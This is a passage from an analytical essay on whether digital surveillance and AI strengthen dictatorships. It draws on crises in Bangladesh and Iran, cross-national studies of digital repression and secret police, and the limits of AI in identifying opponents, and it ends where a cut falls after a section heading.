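In July 2024 students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Police and ruling-party supporters attacked them, and the protests grew. The government shut down the internet on 18 July, then imposed a curfew and sent in the army. In the last week of July detectives detained six of the movement's coordinators and released a video of the six calling off the protests. Other students said the statement was forced and kept protesting, and by early August they were demanding Hasina's resignation.

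This repression targeted correctly identified people, but it failed because the movement no longer depended on them. Much of the other repression was indiscriminate. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August.

On the night of 4 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals and decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, two serving officers told Reuters. The next day huge crowds marched into Dhaka, and Hasina fled to India. As in Leipzig in 1989, armed men held back in front of a crowd. Hasina could have stayed in power longer if the soldiers had fired, but perhaps not much longer, because the police had been shooting at protesters for weeks and the crowds had kept growing.

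More data about the students would not have changed the generals' decision. Information about the generals might have helped Hasina more, but Waker had been in the job for only six weeks and was related to her by marriage, so she had personal reasons to trust him.

The surveillance equipment that Hasina's government bought remained after the government fell. The interim government dismissed and arrested the heads of the NTMC and the police's Special Branch, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA, 2025). A year after Hasina's fall, Channel i Online's *Is the government still eavesdropping on citizens’ phones?* (2025) reported the Tech Global Institute's finding that the state could eavesdrop as before. The interim government later decided to abolish the NTMC and prohibit internet shutdowns, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Surveillance and Sovereignty*.

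### Iran's cameras and the dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her clothing, and months of protest followed under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". The government then installed street cameras with AI software to detect women who broke the dress code. In 2023 police said they would text warnings to women the cameras identified. They also impounded cars whose drivers or passengers had uncovered hair.

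Cameras are less likely than patrols to provoke a riot. Officers who drag a woman into a van may start one, as Amini's arrest had shown, whereas a woman caught on camera gets a text message when she is alone. But many women kept uncovering their hair, and Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the cameras were failing to stop them even before the uprising of 2026.

A police force that identifies a thousand offenders a day still has to fine them, seize their cars or put them on trial, and each penalty can anger another family. The cameras probably made some women more careful, but nobody has a good estimate of how many, because researchers cannot observe how women would have behaved on the same streets without cameras.

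### The uprising of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, people began protesting in Tehran's bazaar over the economy. Iran Human Rights' *Protester Negin Ghadimi Died in Father’s Arms; Execution Threats Against Protesters Continue* reports that the protests had reached all 31 provinces and around 190 cities by 8 January. There is little public evidence of what the security services expected in December. Once the protests began, however, the government had eleven days to watch them spread, and people still joined them despite its surveillance cameras.

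On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet. That night and the next, security forces carried out the worst of the killing. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* describes men firing heavy weapons from rooftops in Mashhad, and cites a source who said that forces had also used heavy weapons in three western cities.

The number of dead is still in dispute:

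- Iran's government gave a figure of 3,117 on 21 January, according to DW.
- Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, had by then counted at least 3,428 protesters, including only deaths it could verify.
- The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency, evidently the US-based HRANA, that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091.
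- The television channel Iran International claimed more than 12,000 deaths on 8 and 9 January alone, and CBS News cited two sources inside Iran for a total of about 20,000. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* lists both figures as unverified.
- Other reports put the total above 30,000, as Salari (2026), in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, noted.

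HRANA's count is the best minimum estimate. Gulf News' *Death toll from a crackdown on protests in Iran 'at least 5,000'*, an Associated Press report, says that the agency was accurate in earlier unrest, whereas the government has undercounted deaths or not reported them. If every case under investigation in late January proved to be a death, HRANA's total would be about 23,300. Estimates above that number rely on sources that outsiders cannot check.

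The blackout and the killing fit Gohdes's pattern, in which shutdowns accompany indiscriminate violence. But a lack of data on individuals was not why soldiers fired from rooftops in Mashhad. The government more likely wanted to clear the streets at once, and cut the internet to stop protesters from coordinating and the world from watching. *Together, we can release Iran's chokehold*, a campaign page from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, also describes shutdowns as cover for killing.

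The men with guns obeyed, and that decided the outcome. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime used foreign Shia militias as well as its own forces, and foreigners are less likely to have relatives in the crowd. A ruler in Hasina's position, whose army refuses to obey, has nobody else to send unless machines can do the soldiers' work.

Surveillance may have mattered more afterwards. By 28 January, HRANA had recorded 42,324 arrests and another 11,026 people summoned by security agencies. Camera footage and phone records would help the police trace that many people, but the arrest figures do not show how the police found them.

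### Iran since the uprising

RTÉ reported in late January that the clerical leadership was still in place and that many of its opponents saw foreign intervention as the most likely source of change. War with the United States and Israel followed, and by 1 March an attack had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Files on Iranian protesters offered no protection against such an attack. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. In July Mojtaba missed his father's public funeral ceremonies, and he had still not appeared in public or on video since taking office, according to The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026). By Geddes and colleagues' definition, the succession was a change of leader within one regime, which has lasted since 1979.

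The government also kept its people offline for much of the year. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes a gradual return of access after an 88-day blackout. The most recent accounts come from Iran News Update, a site that supports the opposition. In November, *Iran’s Regime Deploys 60,000 Security Forces in Tehran* (Miller, 2026) reported that the government had put 60,000 men on full alert in the capital for fear of another uprising. If that is even roughly right, the leadership does not trust its cameras to prevent unrest there. In December, *Iran’s Internet* (Novak, 2026) reported that access was still restricted and becoming more expensive.

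### Why three crises cannot give a rate

The fall of two of these three regimes does not show how often regimes with digital surveillance fall, because all three countries were chosen for having had a crisis. If police elsewhere read a group's messages and arrest its members before they can call a march, nobody outside the security service may ever hear of it.

Studying only visible uprisings can reverse the conclusion about whether surveillance helps regimes survive. For example, two groups of dictatorships might each face 100 attempts to start an uprising. In the first group, which has little surveillance, all 100 attempts become uprisings and 30 bring down a government. In the second, the police use surveillance to stop 80 attempts before anyone marches. The 20 they miss are the broadest and angriest, and ten of those bring down a government. Someone who studied only the visible uprisings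 would find that they succeeded half the time in the second group and 30 per cent of the time in the first. That person might conclude that surveillance harmed the governments using it, even though it reduced the number of collapses from 30 to ten.

These numbers are invented, and it could equally be true that the police in quiet countries had nothing to stop. The crises in Syria, Bangladesh and Iran can't show which explanation is right. They do show that digital surveillance is not enough to prevent a mass uprising or to save a government whose soldiers will not fight. To learn how much surveillance changes the odds of an uprising or a collapse, researchers also have to count the years when neither happened, in dictatorships with a lot of surveillance and in those with little.

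## Evidence across many dictatorships

Frantz and colleagues scored digital repression in every dictatorship for each year from 2001 to 2017, then compared the scores with protests and regime collapses. Scoring every year let them include quiet years as well as crises. They found fairly consistent evidence that digital repression reduces protest, but only weak evidence that it keeps regimes in power longer.

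### What the index measures

The Digital Society Project asks experts on each country how its government behaves online. Frantz and colleagues combined the answers to six of its questions:

- How much does the government censor social media?
- How closely does it monitor political content there?
- How often does it shut down social media?
- How often does it shut down the internet?
- How often does it block political information on websites?
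- How widely do people use social media that the government or its agents control?

Governments that score high on one of the six questions usually score high on the others, so the index combines all six as measures of a single tendency. One unit on the index is slightly more than a standard deviation among dictatorships.

The index is a poor measure of information-processing capacity because only its question about monitoring concerns collecting information on people. Shutting down the internet takes little skill, and it can even deprive the police of information, as Gohdes argued from the Syrian war. South Sudan and Myanmar have higher average scores than China.

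The index of experts' ratings also correlates only weakly with two separate counts of internet shutdowns, at 0.20 and 0.25 (1 would be perfect agreement). Frantz and colleagues point out that those counts include many local shutdowns, while the experts judge the country as a whole. The two counts hardly agree with each other either, so the weak correlations may not be due to errors in the experts' ratings.

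### Digital repression and protest

In an average year, a dictatorship in the sample had a 58 per cent chance of at least one anti-government protest with 50 or more participants. When a regime's digital repression rose by one unit, that chance was 4 to 6 percentage points lower the following year. The number of protests also fell, by roughly 6 to 10 per cent. These estimates compare each regime with itself over time and adjust for factors such as population and the government's technical abilities.

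The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Alternative models also link more digital repression to fewer protests, though the link is not always statistically significant at the usual level. But in some of these models the estimated reduction is 10 to 30 points, several times the main estimate.

Frantz and colleagues give Cambodia as an example. After a fraudulent election in 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government briefly blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. However, the government also used brute force, so it is unclear from Cambodia alone how much the online measures contributed to the decline.

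A similar problem could affect the statistics, because a ruler who is tightening control in general may censor the internet and jail opposition leaders in the same year. The estimate remained significant after separate adjustments for physical repression and political rights, so this explanation is less likely. In the stricter of two sets of checks, however, it lost significance after adjustment for either trade or the independence of the courts.

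When governments increased digital repression, torture and political killings by the state tended to increase too, so digital repression did not replace violence. Frantz and colleagues think governments used what they learned online to choose their victims more precisely. In Egypt, for instance, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. But the statistics on torture and killing cannot confirm that repression became more targeted, because they measure only the amount of violence and not whether it hit the intended people.

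### Digital repression and collapse

The models of regime survival cover 929 regime-years and include 35 of the 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017. The other six are missing mostly because of incomplete data.

When Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships with each other, those that scored one unit higher had a risk of collapse the next year that was about 1.3 percentage points lower. The average risk was 3.7 per cent, so this is about a third lower. When they compared each regime with itself over time, a one-unit increase in the score was associated with a risk only 0.4 percentage points lower.

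If the yearly risk is constant, the expected length of rule is 1 divided by that risk. A risk of 3.7 per cent gives 1/0.037, or about 27 years.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Expected rule | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (average) | 27 years | 69% |
| 3.3% (0.4 points lower) | 30 years | 71% |
| 2.4% (1.3 points lower) | 42 years | 78% |

Fifteen extra years would matter greatly to people living under such a regime, but the estimate behind the 42 years is fragile. With a standard error of about 0.6 points, the estimate is on the edge of statistical significance. The working paper marks it as significant in a table but calls it insignificant in the text. In two other models the estimate was negative but far from significant, and in another it was positive.

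Permanent differences between countries, such as geography, cannot distort the comparison over time. It estimates a reduction of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.4, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 1.2 points to an increase of 0.4. The method also relies on changes in regimes' scores, and many scores barely changed in those years. The result therefore does not show that digital repression has no effect on survival.

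Frantz and colleagues suggest that their estimates would become significant if the sample were twice as large and showed the same pattern. This is too optimistic for their simplest model, where the estimate is −0.169 and the standard error is 0.159. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the data would cut this one by only about 30 per cent. Significance would require about 3.4 times as much data, or nearly 120 collapses, which would take about 58 years of observation at the 2001–2017 rate.

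*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) provides similar scores for 2004 to 2024, based on eight questions instead of six. It does not estimate regime survival, but researchers could use it to study seven more years of regime collapses.

### The stronger claim in Foreign Affairs

The same three researchers, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, sounded much more confident in the magazine Foreign Affairs. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, they said that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than both their predecessors and their less technologically savvy peers.

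The comparison with peers covers 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. Between 2000 and 2017, 37 of them collapsed, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. But the survivors also had more technical capacity, which may have helped them in other ways. The averages also cover different years. A regime that fell in 2003 has scores only from years when digital repression was lower everywhere, while a survivor's average includes the 2010s. The general rise was modest, so this probably explains only part of the gap. Tunisia's regime fell in 2011 despite having one of the highest scores.

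Fewer protests also cannot easily explain a 1.3-point reduction in collapse risk. By the article's count, protests ended ten of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, and elections ended another 19. (The working paper ranks protests equal with elections as a cause of collapse, which does not fit these numbers.) If one unit of digital repression lowers the yearly chance of protest from 58 to 53 per cent, or by about a twelfth, and collapses through protests and elections fall by the same proportion, the total risk of collapse would drop only from 3.7 to about 3.5 per cent. So either digital repression is much better at preventing the few protests that bring down governments than protests in general, or most of the 1.3 points comes from other differences between the regimes.

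### Ten years before 2000, 25 years since

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues wrote that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since 2000.

The higher figure must come largely from regimes that were already old when digital tools spread, such as China's (dating from 1949) and Jordan's (1946), because the data end in 2017, before any regime founded after 2000 could have reached 25 years.

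The typical age of dictatorships can also rise without any of them becoming less likely to collapse. Suppose 50 regimes take power in 1960, each with a 4 per cent risk of collapse every year, and no new ones appear. In 1970 about 33 are left, all ten years old. In 2000 about ten are left, all 40 years old, and each still has a 4 per cent risk of collapse every year.

Between 1946 and 2000, 198 dictatorships collapsed, or 3.6 a year. Between 2001 and 2017, the rate was 2.4 a year. This suggests that dictatorships became somewhat more durable, though the comparison is rough because the number of dictatorships also changed.

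The decline of coups accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall in regime collapses. Coups ended about 1.2 regimes a year in the earlier period and 0.2 in the later one. Protests brought down about 0.6 regimes a year in both periods, and their share of collapses grew because coups became rarer.

It is hard to credit internet censorship with the decline of coups, which were most frequent in the 1960s and 1970s. Rulers may have intercepted phone calls to watch their officers, but we could learn little about that from an index of blocked websites and censored posts.

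Revolutions, meanwhile, became more frequent. Measured against the regime data of Geddes and colleagues, they rose from about 2.0 per 100 autocratic country-years before 2000 to about 4.5 afterwards. The later rate is higher than the rate at which regimes collapsed for any reason, so many of these revolutions presumably failed or removed a leader but not the regime.

This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that new technology has, on balance, protected dictators from their own people. At most, technology may have helped them survive a larger share of the uprisings they faced. But the rise does not show that digital repression failed. Phones and social media make organising easier, and there might have been even more revolutions if governments had left the internet alone.

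### Secret police and protest

Secret police are a more direct measure of a government's effort to learn about its opponents. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl counted an agency as secret police only if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence, and used violent methods such as torture or indefinite detention.

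Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, found secret police organizations in 31 per cent of the country-years they studied in non-democracies from 1950 to 2018. The share was 47 per cent under ruling parties, 27 per cent under monarchies and military regimes, and 24 per cent under personal dictators.

Choulis and colleagues compared protest levels in 111 of these countries from 1962 to 2010, using a score that combines eight protest datasets. A country's score was 0.27 lower when it had secret police than when it did not. That difference is larger than the fall in Poland's score when it became independent of Soviet control in 1990, or in South Africa's after the 1994 elections.

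A yes-or-no measure of secret police treats the Stasi the same as an agency with a few hundred officers, so the study shows whether having secret police matters but not whether better-informed secret police matter more. The corrected study of Polish towns, which counted officers, could not establish whether having more officers raised or lowered protest.

New rulers often abolish the secret police they inherit, so many comparisons within a country also compare different regimes. A change in protest might then come from the new government's other policies. When Choulis and colleagues compared only years under the same regime, the estimate became less precise.

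They infer that secret police can help autocracies survive, because popular uprisings and elections cause most regime changes. They did not test this directly. A simple test would be misleading, because secret police are most common under ruling parties, and a disciplined party could keep a regime in power even without secret police.

### Secret police and physical abuse

Mehrl and Choulis found that countries with secret police scored, on average, 0.35 to 0.49 points lower on a scale of respect for people's physical safety, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. Earlier studies had reported that surveillance reduced physical abuse in some places. Secret police could make a government less violent overall if they help it to target its repression.

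Some of that difference follows from the definition, which requires an agency to use violence before it counts as secret police. Secret police were associated with more abuse only in their first three years. Mehrl and Choulis think a new service uses violence to build a reputation and can later rely on fear. This fits the Soviet experience, in which the KGB could deal with many people through warnings because people knew what its predecessors had done. It also means that a country with an old secret police force may be quiet because of violence decades earlier.

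Abuse was also higher where the secret police had two or more rival forces, such as presidential guards, but not where they had one or none. This supports Greitens's argument that officers in competing agencies have career reasons to be brutal.

### Where rulers create secret police

Rulers may create secret police because they already face a threat. *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) examined the conditions that preceded the creation of 31 such agencies in 29 countries between 1951 and 2018. It began with dozens of possible predictors and used a statistical procedure to drop those that added little predictive power.

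New secret police agencies were more likely where there was more protest, where organised movements opposed the whole political system, where the country had international rivals, and where neighbouring countries had successful coups. Coup attempts and civil wars at home did not make them more likely. Mehrl and colleagues conclude that rulers create secret police while a threat is still building, because by the time of an open crisis it may be too late or too dangerous to set up a powerful new agency.

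The procedure used the same 31 cases to choose the predictors and estimate their effects, so the results are probably less certain than the standard errors imply. The standard errors are already large, with 0.28 for the protest estimate of 0.45.

Still, these findings support the concern about reverse causation. Protest comes before secret police as well as after them, so simple comparisons would tend to understate how much secret police prevent. Two other patterns could push the error in the opposite direction:

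- Rulers who created secret police also tended to have richer countries, larger military budgets and more personal power, any of which might have helped them control protest anyway.
- If a ruler creates an agency when protest is unusually high, protest may fall back to its normal level by itself, and the agency will get the credit.

Choulis and colleagues adjusted for national income and personal rule, and examined trends in protest before the agencies appeared. These precautions reduce both problems but cannot rule out that a ruler had private information about coming unrest.

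Young regimes were also more likely than old ones to create secret police. Researchers studying survival would have to compare regimes of the same age, or they could mistake the dangers of a regime's early years for an effect of its secret police.

### Being able to act and choosing to

Frantz and colleagues built a second index to measure how well a state could watch and control people, rather than how much it does so. They based it on experts' answers about whether the government has the skills and staff to defend against cyberattacks, shut down the internet, filter it, and enforce its rules on online content.

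This index of digital capacity predicts regime survival better than digital repression does. Regimes that scored one unit higher than others had a collapse risk 2.0 points lower (standard error 0.7). Within the same regime over time, a one-unit increase was associated with a risk 0.9 points lower (standard error 0.4). Both estimates hold the level of digital repression constant. The relationship was statistically significant in three of five models and had the same sign in the other two.

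One explanation is that capable governments rarely need to use these tools, because people know the government could use them. Another is that a state that can hire good engineers can usually also collect taxes and pay its soldiers on time. The models adjust for income per head, but income does not measure how well a government is run. None of the four questions covers whether a government has an accurate population register or knows what its citizens think. The result is therefore some evidence that competent states last longer, but only indirect evidence about the role of information.

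V-Dem's *Information and Revolution* (2017) summarises a related test by the political scientist Steven Lloyd Wilson. He compared how well governments understood information technology with how well their populations did. Of 26 regime changes in autocracies between 2000 and 2013, only five happened where the government's advantage was above the median. About a sixth of the autocracies in that group changed regime, compared with nearly half of the others. When governments with a technical advantage fell, the transition tended to be more violent.

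A government can have a large advantage simply because few of its citizens use computers, and the five cases include Haiti. They also include Morocco, where Frantz and colleagues count a single regime since 1956, so the test relies on a looser definition of regime change than theirs. It also measures the balance between rulers and ruled more than how much a government knows.

A state that collects good information can also decide who else sees it. According to *Transparency Protest and Autocratic Instability*, more transparent autocracies had more protests and strikes and a higher risk of losing power through mass unrest or a transition to democracy, but a lower risk of coups.

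*Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) offers a reason a ruler might accept that trade. Publishing economic information makes it easier for the public to mobilise, so rivals within the elite have more to fear from a popular revolt and are less likely to challenge the leader. A finance minister may put up with a leader he dislikes if he knows that a split at the top could bring crowds into the streets and force everyone in government out of office.

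These are associations, and transparent autocracies may differ from secretive ones in many other ways. But they give reason to doubt that being better informed always makes a state safer. The same unemployment figures could help a ruler spot trouble, show citizens that their problems are widespread, and discourage cabinet members from plotting against the ruler.

### Buying surveillance from abroad

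The Stasi took decades to train its officers and recruit its informants. A government today can import much of its surveillance equipment and train staff to use it in a few months. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues reported that the Chinese company Huawei had installed digital surveillance systems in more than a dozen autocracies. Democracies export surveillance technology too. American companies sold facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Israeli and Italian companies sold surveillance software to Uganda.

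Carrozza and colleagues argue that these imports matter most for governments that could not have built such systems themselves. China added AI to a working network of human watchers, whereas a weaker state that buys a complete package may go from knowing very little about its opponents to being able to track their phones. Carrozza and colleagues worry most about countries that are becoming authoritarian, where a new ruler could get powers that once took decades to develop.

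The argument is plausible for collecting information. But someone still has to act on that information, which is why Pei doubts that China's cameras will work as well elsewhere. Bangladesh bought a lot of foreign equipment and still lost control of the streets. Weak states may benefit most from new information, though they may also leave the most of it unused.

Reverse causation would also affect export statistics, since a government that fears an uprising has more reason to buy the technology. A fair test would compare similar weak states that got the technology at different times for reasons unrelated to unrest, such as a supplier's offer of financing, and follow them long enough to see some of them collapse.

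### Surveillance inside the ruling group

The decline of coups did much to lengthen dictators' rule, so the effect of surveillance on insiders may matter more than its effect on protesters. *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026) compared 65 authoritarian regimes in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and other regions between 2000 and 2023. After regimes adopted AI surveillance, their elites became more cohesive and power became more concentrated in the leader. The ruling coalition shrank, the ruling party's local branches grew stronger, and opposition parties held fewer seats in parliament.

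Martínez Pérez argues that when officials know the ruler can watch them, they stop talking frankly to each other, which makes it harder for them to bargain with him as a group. The ruler can then drop some of his allies, because he no longer needs them to tell him who is disloyal.

The results come from comparing each regime with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries do not explain them. But a leader who is already taking power from his colleagues may buy surveillance technology as part of the same effort. The technology would then be as much a sign of growing personal rule as a cause of it.

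The finding on cohesion should also be interpreted cautiously, because the argument predicts that officials, the people best placed to remove the ruler, will hide their real opinions (preference falsification). An outside expert asked to rate a ruling party's unity might not be able to tell loyalty from fear, and the ruler might not either.

The study does not measure how long the regimes lasted, and its results could imply either longer or shorter survival. A smaller, more frightened coalition contains fewer people who could organise a coup. But each ally the ruler drops is an experienced politician or officer who now has a reason to want him gone, and a regime that depends on one man may have trouble replacing him when he dies.

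## Whether AI can identify opponents and inform the ruler

Surveillance services have often collected more material than their staff could read. The Stasi could tap more telephone calls than its staff could evaluate, and most of what China's rural grid attendants report is trivial. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this reading. Related software transcribes and translates speech, describes videos, and matches a name in one database to a phone number in another. A model can then summarise the results for a busy official.

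AI could greatly reduce the number of police officers needed to monitor messages. If a city's residents send 10 million messages a day and an officer can read 2,000, the police need 5,000 officers to read them all. If a model picks out one message in a thousand for officers to check, five officers are enough, provided it picks the right ones.

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts made a point similar to Truex's. She said that before AI, governments were limited by how many people they could recruit, train and monitor to carry out surveillance. Her colleague Jennifer Pan was less sure that AI would reduce the number of people needed, because the same models also produce large amounts of new text for the police to sort through.

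AI helps more with retrieving, analysing and reporting information than with collecting it or acting on it. It can process the tram mechanics' conversations only if one of them has a phone or the depot has a microphone, and people still have to make any arrests.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Chinese city of Hangzhou announced that its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city, was using the language model DeepSeek-R1 to help process that data. Many local police departments made similar announcements that year, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to link prisoners' communication records, family backgrounds and risk assessments.

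Eefung, a firm in Changsha, markets a tool for writing public opinion reports and claims it makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what these systems can do, and judge that city brains are still at an early stage of using generative AI.

Some governments have used American models. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, described surveillance operations it had found and disrupted between January and July. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), state-linked organisations, contractors and spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents abroad. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) urged AI companies to do more to stop this,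 but all the cases they discuss come from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic can see only what its customers do, and the developer of a freely downloadable model has no such record when a police force runs the model on its own computers.

AI also does much of China's online censorship, including in private conversations. In September 2025, a live microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that when a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality, the message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. A simple list of banned words could have done this without AI.

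A leaked Chinese dataset that TechCrunch examined in 2025 is better evidence of a change in method. It appears to belong to a system that uses a language model to find politically sensitive posts. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, told TechCrunch that this would be much more efficient and precise than keyword filters and manual review.

The Chinese state also wants to read text in languages that commercial models handle badly. Companies have little reason to build good models for 12 million Uyghurs or 6 million Tibetans, so the government funds a laboratory in Beijing that develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory's stated aims include monitoring public opinion and giving early warning of trouble.

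A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in the summer of 2026 forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, which gives the authorities more to monitor. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI can supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. But AI can check what parents say to their children at home only if a device records it.

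### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can filter predictable content and recognise known people. After Nikolay Glukhin held a one-man demonstration in 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified him. (The European Court of Human Rights later ruled in his favour.) But Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can search a whole population for people who will become a threat, which is what rulers would most like it to do.

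A system that identifies opponents gives everyone a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. A high threshold misses real opponents, while a low one also catches innocent people (false positives), whose treatment can turn them and their families against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Leaked documents that Law discusses suggest that security staff face this choice, since analysts using Chinese-made monitoring systems review the alerts and adjust the systems' sensitivity.

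The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. If that means it correctly classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of everyone else, it flags on average 9.9 of the ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

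They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the police can run a second test on the people flagged by the first, and then a third. If every test is 99 per cent accurate and errs independently of the others, the number of innocent people still flagged falls quickly.

| Tests that a person must fail | Threats flagged | Innocents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
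| Two | 9.8 | about 100 |
| Three | 9.7 | about 1 |

The three tests could be a score based on phone records, a language model's reading of the person's messages, and an informant's report. The KGB similarly checked one informant's story about Algirdas Aulas against the accounts of others. Finding dissidents can therefore be possible even when they are rare, but it depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes and whether dissidents leave any evidence the tests can detect.

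### When more tests stop helping

In practice, different tests often wrongly flag the same people. A dissident's sister who has no interest in politics may phone him every week, visit his flat and read everything he sends her. Tests of her calls, movements and messages would all flag her. If 5,000 of the 10,000 innocent people are like her, about 5,000 will still be on the list whether the regime runs three tests or thirty.

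Models that learned from the same police records would also tend to share errors. A human officer could correct some of these errors, but only if free to disagree. In Xinjiang, an early policing system wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question. In Shanghai, prosecutors who decide not to prosecute someone when their AI system recommended it have to explain why and complete an approval form. Under rules like these, officials will often repeat the system's mistakes.

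People who have not yet done anything are even harder to find. Many of the East Germans who joined the Monday marches in 1989 had never attracted the Stasi's attention. If six of the ten threats have not yet decided to protest, their records contain nothing to detect, and three excellent tests will find about four of the ten, even with faster computers.

Opponents who know about the tests also change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. When police start to rely on certain words or journeys, people use other words and leave their phones at home. But evasion can also leave evidence. If the same eight phones stay at home every Thursday evening, a system that looks for unusual patterns might detect this.

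A regime may also accept many false positives. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials tolerate many to avoid missing a real threat. Ten thousand people in a million is 1 per cent, and Pei estimates that China's two main watch lists already cover almost that share of the population. The police can monitor most people on such a list by computer, visit some before a sensitive anniversary and detain a few.

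Whether this provokes a backlash depends on how many people it affects and how badly. Pan thinks the 2022 lockdowns set off protests because they disrupted daily life for a large share of the population, whereas people who notice only a drop in street crime have little reason to object to cameras. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance could produce less backlash and so strengthen the system. This is a good reply to Anastasopoulos and Lian, who say that better AI can only shift the trade-off, because a shift from, for example, 10,000 wrongly flagged people to 100 would matter a great deal to a government.

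The argument that a perfect police state is out of reach is right, but no dictatorship has needed one to survive. That argument applies most strongly to a ruler who acts harshly on a single score without checking it.

### Self-censorship and training data

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression limits what AI can learn, which he calls the "authoritarian data problem". A censorship model needs examples of the posts it is supposed to catch, but people who fear punishment do not write them. As repression increases, the data contain less useful information and the model performs worse.

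Self-censorship is common in China. In a survey reported in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4 per cent of 523 social media users admitted to at least some self-censorship. Their reasons included avoiding deleted posts, suspended accounts and police summonses. They were more careful when reposting than when commenting.

To test his argument, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a political-sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had developed (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when "people reveal their true preferences", according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

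Giving the model more Weibo data barely helped. A hypothetical example shows why. Ten million posts might include 1,000 that mock a leader with a pun and none that openly call for him to resign. Another 10 million might add 1,000 more puns but still no open calls for his resignation. If thousands of people then call for him to resign during a crisis, the model has no earlier examples to compare their posts with.

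The model did become significantly more accurate after training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which contained the kind of criticism that people on Weibo had kept to themselves. Free speech abroad can therefore help a censor at home. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes this effect as one half of a two-way flow of data between democracies and autocracies. Law doubts that foreign posts can fully close the gap, because people writing freely on Twitter do not use the same slang and coded jokes as people trying to get past a censor on Weibo.

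Yang's finding concerns recognising sensitive posts, which is only part of what a regime wants from AI. In *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found a notable gap between the decisions of a commercial censorship system and those of human censors. They concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. A system that misjudges many individual posts could still give the police a useful picture of who talks to whom about what.

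Companies also employ people to handle what the models miss. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers, many of them offering 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Employers wanted "political acumen" and the ability to spot emerging topics, and they expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. In a crisis, reviewers could label a new slogan within hours, and the model could then start to catch it. A crowd may have time to gather before that happens, but the model would not keep missing the slogan for the whole crisis. A government can also turn off the internet, as Iran's did in January 2026.

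### Feedback that misleads rulers

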